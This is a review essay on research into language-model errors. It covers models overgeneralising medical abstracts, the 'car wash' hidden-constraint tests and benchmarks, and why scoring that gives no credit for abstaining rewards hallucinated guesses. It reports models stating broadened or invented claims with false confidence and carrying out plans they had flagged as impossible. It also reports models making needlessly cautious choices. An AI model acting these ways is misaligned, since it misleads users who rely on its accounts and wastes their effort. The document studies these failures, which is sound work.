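A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it used one of these forms and its source did not. The most common change was from a claim about a specific group to a generic. The table shows what percentage of the 100 medical abstracts, and of some of the models' summaries of them, contained a generalised conclusion.

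| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model here except Claude, and roughly doubled their odds across the study. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling a person not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. A more direct remedy would be to name the limits the model should keep, such as the population, dose and duration, but none of their three prompts did this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion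 by 76%.

Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals overall, but this offers limited reassurance. On the medical abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice that of the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those that experts wrote for other clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, covering the same 100 medical articles. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion, which the paper also describes as being nearly five times as likely, although odds are different from probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, their odds would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 and a probability of 55%,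 which is less than three times 20%. No Claude model took part in this comparison.

The coding records the form of a sentence, not whether it is false. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation, and so does the much more serious change in the dulaglutide summary. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether other evidence supported the broader claims. They argue that a person who asks for a summary should get the claims in the text.

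The supplied document included the limits, so these errors can't come from missing knowledge. They are most like the kiwi advice that never mentions flightlessness. Many of the widened claims also contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", which lower the expressed confidence but don't restore the missing limit. For example, "dulaglutide may be effective" still doesn't indicate that the trial result covers 26 weeks.

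According to Abassy and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Peters and others found that models rated scientific generics as more generalisable and more credible than people did. If so, a model that summarises another model's summary could widen the claim again.

### When leaving out an exception is reasonable

People make many of the same errors. They tend to agree that "All ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do. Of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 108 contained a generalised conclusion before any model processed them. The study also compared the models with writers at *NEJM Journal Watch*, who are unusually careful. Press officers, who have reasons to make a finding sound important, might have done no better than the models. In medicine, the strongest models of 2025 matched physicians on questions designed to mislead both.

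Listing every exception would often make an answer worse. "Birds fly, except penguins, kiwis, ostriches, newly hatched chicks and birds with broken wings" is more accurate than "Birds fly" but less useful to almost everyone. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also found that some models that reasoned at length rejected sensible conclusions because an exception existed somewhere.

An exception matters when it would change what the reader does. A general answer about birds can leave out the kiwi, but not if the reader owns one. The second failure in the kiwi example, knowing the exception but not mentioning it, is therefore the most important to measure in ordinary use, yet these experiments measure it least. The dulaglutide summary is harder to excuse. A reader who only wants to know what the drug is for doesn't need the dose, but a doctor deciding whether to keep a teenager on it for two years needs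 to know that the trial result covers six months.

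## The car wash question: a condition nobody states

A model can have learned that kiwis are flightless and still recommend a net to keep them in. In February 2026 people found the same kind of failure in a question about a car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The writer told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

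The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines which answer is right. Unlike the exceptions in medicine, recognizing it takes no specialist knowledge. Jo connects the failure to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about an action has to work out which facts the action leaves unchanged, and it has no general method for telling which unstated facts matter. Walking to the car wash moves the person but not the car. The question leaves out the car's location, so whoever answers has to supply it and see that it matters.

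### Right answers and wrong reasons

Later the same month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose walking. Over ten runs, five models were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. Those 33 had an intrinsic confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, as measured by repeated answers, so asking again would not have revealed any doubt.

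Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose driving, which is fewer than one might expect. Some of the rest may have answered without much thought, but only seven of the 53 models had a higher success rate than people did over ten runs.

Some models gave the right answer for odd reasons. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them takes energy. It made the same argument in the ten later runs but chose walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

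Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means*, attributes most of the failures to smaller models and to models with thinking switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and lighter model, was right all ten times.

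### How strongly the models favoured walking

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the preference directly in seven open models. They gave each model the question, with the car wash 100 metres away, started its reply with "Final:", and read off the probabilities of the two possible answers. Their score is the logarithm of the odds of walking against driving:

$$s = \ln p(\text{WALK}) - \ln p(\text{DRIVE}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{WALK})}{p(\text{DRIVE})}$$

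A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and for a score $s$, $e^s$ gives the odds of "walk" over "drive". Six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. A score of +2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, or a 90% probability of "walk" if no other answer is possible. A score of +13.8 means odds of nearly a million to one, so a program sampling from those probabilities would almost never output "drive".

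The preference did not weaken steadily as models got larger. Among the Qwen3 models, the average score was +13.8 at 4 billion parameters, +4.7 at 8 billion, +12.0 at 14 billion and +5.9 at 32 billion. The method doesn't let a model write anything before it answers, so these scores describe only immediate answers.

The exception was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged −2.4, or odds of 11 to 1 in favour of driving. On this evidence alone, it seems to be the only model that accounted for the car.

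### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues tested that impression by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed at the destination and the sensible answer depends on distance. The table gives each model's score at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
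|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

If the need for the car decided the answer, the car wash score would be below zero at every distance and would hardly change, because a car has to be at the car wash whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. No model behaved like that. In all seven, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but from a lower starting point:

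$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is the average difference the car makes, which ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The need for the car is therefore added to the other considerations, and a short distance can outweigh it.

Qwen3-4B had the largest shift, −10.1, but still recommended walking because it favoured walking so heavily to begin with. GPT-OSS-120B shifted by only −2.5, but it correctly recommended driving because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

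The equation is only approximate. Two curves that both fall with distance will correlate even if the gap between them varies. Qwen3-4B's gap, for example, was 13.9 at 10 metres, compared with an average of 10.1. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking for coffee even at 100 kilometres, so its scores probably include a bias towards the word "walk" that has little to do with travel. A shift can also be large enough to work like a rule. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models made the right choice at every price.

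GPT-OSS-120B's success didn't carry over to other tests. In Wunderlich's version it chose driving once in ten runs.

### Five kinds of unstated condition

Li and colleagues next built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, suggests one action. In 142 of them, a hidden constraint rules it out. The researchers asked 14 models each question ten times, and one of the 14, Qwen3-32B, also graded the replies.

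| Type of condition | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | A sofa is too heavy to carry home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on it and GPT-OSS-120B 31.7%, although both did much better on the other types. Accuracy also fell as the misleading detail got stronger. In 19 scenarios, each written in three versions, accuracy was 84% when the detail was weak, 76% when it was moderate and 70% when it was strong ("literally 50 meters").

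These results support the simple account in which models overlook unstated conditions, but they come from questions in which the condition always applies. A model that had learned to recommend driving whenever a question mentioned a car would do well on presence without considering the purpose of the trip. HOB also included rewritten questions without the condition, and accuracy on those averaged 73.9%, lower than on the originals. But the rewrites changed too much else to show whether models rely on such a shortcut. Their length differed from the originals' by ten words on average, and some described a different errand entirely.

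### The same question without the condition

CORE-100, the third test by Li and colleagues, consists of 100 scenarios in closely matched pairs. In one pair, the user has a couch in the first scenario and a lamp in the second. A couch is too heavy to carry on foot but a lamp isn't, so changing that one word reverses the sensible choice.

A language model drafted the scenarios. Five human raters judged each version of 141 candidates, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two further reviewers agreed that nothing else of substance had changed. They fixed each batch of questions before testing any model on it.

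Each of ten models then answered each version seven times by choosing between two options. One option, such as driving, respects the condition, and it is the cautious choice when nobody knows whether the condition applies. If $p_A$ is the share of cautious choices when the condition applies and $p_R$ the share when it has been removed, the model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always makes the cautious choice has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is zero, even though it would get full marks on an ordinary test. To score well on selectivity, a model has to change its answer when the condition disappears.

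| Model | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 |
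| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice in every trial where a condition applied, the best result of the ten models. When the condition was removed, it still made the cautious choice in 18.4% of trials, which gives a selectivity of 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816 and puts it fourth. Its errors were consistent, so asking it again would rarely have revealed them. The published counts imply that it was right in all seven attempts at 81 of the questions without a condition, and that it made the cautious choice about 97% of the time on the other 19.

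All ten models made more errors of this kind than of the car wash kind. A model that correctly answers "drive" may therefore have accounted for the need for the car, or it may only tend to recommend driving. Distinguishing the two requires also asking about an errand that doesn't need the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash.

The figures don't show that a model considered the unstated condition when it made the cautious choice. Li and colleagues measured only choices, and a general preference for driving would produce the same result. The two errors also have different consequences. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still comes home with one, but someone who walks to have a car washed has wasted the trip. Selectivity counts the errors equally, so a user who cares mostly about avoiding failed plans might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, even though DeepSeek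 R1 ranks higher. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the ratings behind it were used to decide which questions to keep in the test.

The models again did worst on presence questions. When a condition applied, they chose correctly as a group in 73% of trials on presence questions and in 92–100% on the other types. In the same kind of trial, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time on presence questions and every time on the other four types. The models as a group made needlessly cautious choices at similar rates across all five types, from 19% to 28%.

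Li and colleagues also tested a version of each question that stated the missing fact, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. They compared it with a version that added an irrelevant fact, such as one about the couch's cover. Stating the missing fact raised the share of correct choices by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and by 11–12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. Those models could use the fact once it was in the prompt, so they resemble a model that knows kiwis are flightless but doesn't mention it unprompted.

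### Noticing an obstacle and carrying on

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (July 2026) call it salience bias when prominent details, especially numbers, distract a model from an unstated requirement. Their 1,145 questions ask for a calculation or plan that can't work. In one, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of goods at a supermarket with 28 amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect after a discount. A good reply explains that the supermarket won't take the tokens.

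The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, gave such a reply to 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. These rates don't indicate how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until strong models failed them and kept only those that produced failures. They used four of the 12 tested models in that selection.

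The models failed in two ways that a count of wrong answers would combine. DeepSeek R1 carried out the task without objecting in 59.7% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 28.6%, but in another 44% it pointed out the problem early and then completed the plan anyway. When several paragraphs of costs and schedules follow the objection, a user may well think it is minor.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. They took the replies in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked the same models about the impossible step alone, without the numbers or the story. The models then answered correctly in 90–97% of cases. That is hardly surprising, because their first replies had already mentioned the obstacle. The experiment didn't cover the replies that raised no objection, where a lack of knowledge would be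 most likely.

Telling the models to check first whether the tools and conditions met the task's basic requirements raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other instructions raised scores by 18 to 22 points. Since every question contained an impossible step, these results can't show whether the same instructions would lead a model to wrongly find obstacles in sound plans.

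### Prompts that make the model state the goal

Jo's fix for the car wash question was STAR (situation, task, action, result), a template from job interviews. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 attempts. When instructed to fill in the four parts in order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. When told instead that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in only 6 of 20.

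The task line seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described a trip for the person as well. Once "get your car to the car wash" is in the text, every later token depends on it, much as facts a model recalls in its thinking can cue an answer.

The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model was right in 100 of 100 attempts. Jo then put the template inside an interview coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, and accuracy fell to 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the template and said that the car had to be driven there.

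Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. That is plausible, since text written after an answer can't influence that answer. However, the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words, and Jo did not test these instructions separately. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the template may not account for the whole 100%.

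Neither study included an errand that didn't need the car. A model whose instructions lead it to consider getting the car somewhere might also recommend driving to get a gift card, and it would still score 100%.

Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 with three prompts and four models. The prompts asked a model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. The only statistically reliable improvement among the 12 combinations came from the third prompt, the closest to Jo's template, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. The same prompt appeared to lower GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but that result was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

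Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions helped on HOB but not on CORE-100. On HOB, its overall score rose by 9 points when a question counted only if all ten attempts were right. On CORE-100, correct choices rose by 0.4 points out of a possible 8.4 where a condition applied, and needlessly cautious choices rose by 4.9 points where none did. All of the possible gain was on presence, so the prompt hardly reduced the car wash failure. A general drift towards caution doesn't explain the HOB result, because scores there rose both with and without a condition. The two tests also differ in wording, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues don't claim to know which difference matters.

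A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, had the clearest side effect. DeepSeek R1's needlessly cautious choices rose from 12% to 43%, while its accuracy where a condition applied stayed almost the same. A test made up only of questions like the car wash one would not have shown this increase. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, so better wordings may exist, but they would need to be tested on both versions of a question.

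Automatic grading can hide the same error. When GPT-5.4 graded with instructions that described the original condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where that condition no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the reply, it made no mistakes in the sample of 480.

### Newer models and a famous question

Opper has since asked newer models the original question once each. In Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. In Opper's other undated sessions, GPT-5.5 recommended walking, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 recommended driving. The last two gave the reason that the car had to be at the car wash.

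Single replies are weak evidence, as Sonar's reversal showed. The question is also now famous, and Marina Danilevsky, another scientist quoted by IBM, thinks people can no longer reproduce the failure because models have learned the example. GPT-5.5's answer suggests that some have not. Other models may find the answer by searching. In one session, Sonar Pro recommended driving and cited accounts of the car wash test itself.

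Less familiar versions of the question avoid some of this difficulty. One CORE-100 question is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. In July 2026, five months after the original post, the ten models chose driving in 46% of trials on average.

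## A birthday the model never learned: why guesses are plausible and why they are rewarded

In the car wash tests, models often had the missing fact and could use it once the prompt stated it. But rewording a question can't supply a fact the model never stored. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with just the day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

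The three dates contradict one another, which suggests that the model's intrinsic confidence was low, though three attempts are limited evidence. But each reply was a bare date, which sounds certain. Model D in the Harrow Ferry example had the same fault. The required format left no room for a hedge, but the model never declined to answer, even though the instruction allowed it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining makes a model produce plausible dates for birthdays it hasn't learned, and the usual way of grading models then gives developers little reason to train it to stop guessing.

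### Generating a statement and judging one

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, so a proof that models make errors has to rule out such a model or explain what is wrong with it. Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of judging them.

The judging task is to mark each statement in a list as valid or not. Half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do the task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if the probability is above a cut-off of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364.

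The main result links the model's error rate when it writes, $\text{err}$, to its error rate as a judge, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (the letters stand for "is it valid"):

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than the number of errors. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the original text that does.

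The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a judge can go wrong. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the list, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. Suppose instead that the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the original text, and therefore 15% of the list. If $\delta$ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also lie below the cut-off. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the output, and the rest of the 30% must be false.

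For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each gets 1/365, which is just under the cut-off, so as a judge the model rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on half the list. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Nothing lies above the cut-off in either the model's output or the original text, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is

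$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{2}{364} - 0 = 99.5\%$$

The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, its error rate is zero. All of its output is now above the cut-off, while none of the original text is, assuming that text always gives a date. That makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the bound no longer requires any errors. The model avoids errors by no longer imitating the text, but pretraining rewards imitation. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the pretraining penalty, so ordinary training should keep $\delta$ small.

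A model can judge answers poorly for reasons other than missing facts. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its thinking, counts letters reliably. Thinking helps here because spelling follows a rule, but a birthday can't be worked out from a name.

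### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how often a base model will have to guess. This rate is the share of birthday statements in the training text that are about a person whose birthday appears exactly once. If the text has ten birthday statements, eight giving Einstein's birthday and one each for two other people, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

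The calculation uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements so far concern someone who appeared only once, the chance that the next one will concern someone new is also about 20%. A base model can only guess a new person's birthday, so if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The predicted errors are about people who never appeared, and the people who appeared once are used only to estimate how many of those there are.

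The full bound has three corrections and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training statements, and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The first correction is then about half a percentage point. The second depends heavily on the amount of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million statements but only 8% for one million. The 20% figure is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

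The proof also shows that some procedure can learn from the same data, stay calibrated and make errors at no more than about the singleton rate. In principle, a model can therefore learn a fact from a single appearance. Guo and Li's proof covers the opposite case, in which a system has seen every fact but lacks the memory to store them all. A real model hasn't seen every fact and also lacks room for all the facts it has seen.

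Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version that did not cover prompts or "I don't know" replies. One of their examples is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes.

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the same argument predicts few of them, because publications usually appear in several places, such as an author's website, indexes and other papers' reference lists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised paper that *Nature* published in April, suggests that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That agrees with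 the evidence on citations in the section on overshadowing, but it also means that the singleton rate explains only some kinds of error.

### Whether errors are inevitable

The theorem about birthdays assumes that the training text has no errors, that questions are drawn from the same distribution as that text, that right answers are random and independent of one another, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in messier real conditions, for example because real training text contains mistakes. Relaxing the independence assumption could instead reduce errors, because a model may be able to narrow down a fact that isn't quite arbitrary, such as a Frenchwoman's first name.

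The bound applies to any model, but it forces errors only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It has a calculator and a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can move a model away from imitating text, and a later section covers its effect on calibration.

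Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every model a computer can run will inevitably hallucinate. Their proof numbers all models and all possible inputs, then defines the right answer to each input as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. They also use the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer program can do this in every case, so any model that has to answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong.

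In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues had already replied to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by saying that models can abstain when they are uncertain. The first proof by Mohsin and colleagues counts any output that differs from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The second doesn't allow a model to abstain. The two sides mostly disagree about what "hallucination" means. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can decline the questions it would get wrong if it can identify them. The proofs don't show how often a model would fail on questions that people actually ask.

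### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing does better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may well score lower than a partly invented answer.

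A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much this kind of grading can hide. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling the models to make their best guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction about guessing | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
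| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its right answers rise by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers are right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

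Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores influence the choice of data, architectures and training methods throughout development, and so keep models guessing. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it declined most of the questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini. This suggests that accuracy scores may discourage caution without preventing it. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess is still the best option when the search finds nothing.

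### Putting a price on errors

The remedy is an old one from school examinations. Some American tests, including earlier versions of the SAT, took off points for wrong answers, and some Indian entrance examinations have done the same. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

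$$p \times 1 - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t)$ is greater than $(1-p)t$. The product $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$p > t$$

Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. For 75%, the first version of the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, as does the 2026 version. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at about 67%.

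Researchers have used penalties like this before, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. Models can't adapt to a penalty they aren't given, so one that often declines to answer scores better when the penalty is harsh, and one that usually guesses scores better when it is mild. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best at every threshold by declining more often as the penalty rises.

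### What happened when the prompt stated the penalty

To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows scores without and with the safeguard, multiplied by 100. Each wrong answer lowers the net score by one point.

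| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Net score, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but accuracy also fell by 7 points. A developer would therefore adopt the safeguard based on the net score but reject it based on accuracy alone. Abstaining generally loses some right answers, which a later section covers.

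When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every score, including plain accuracy. For plain accuracy, though, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gain in accuracy therefore shows that choosing between two attempts helps a little, not that models can abstain without lowering their accuracy.

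Stating the penalty without the safeguard raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18, while the safeguard alone raised it to 28. In almost every case, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. They still answered far too often and greatly overestimated their chances of being right. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

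Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and go on guessing when it doesn't. The scheme also sorts replies into right, wrong and abstaining, so it has no category for "I would guess the autumn", which may be the most useful reply to a question about a birthday.

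### How far scoring has changed

The most prominent test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score takes off a point for each error, and a second figure measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one:

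$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{unanswered}}$$

A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more than these scores show.

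The lowest hallucination rate has fallen too, from the 17% that Artificial Analysis reported on the older questions in April 2026 to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can get a low rate by declining to answer many questions, and Gemini 4 Argon can't have answered more than about half of them correctly, because it isn't among the top three by net score.

The published figures for two of the leaders imply roughly the following results. The last column shows what the same answers would score if 3 points were deducted for each error.

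| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

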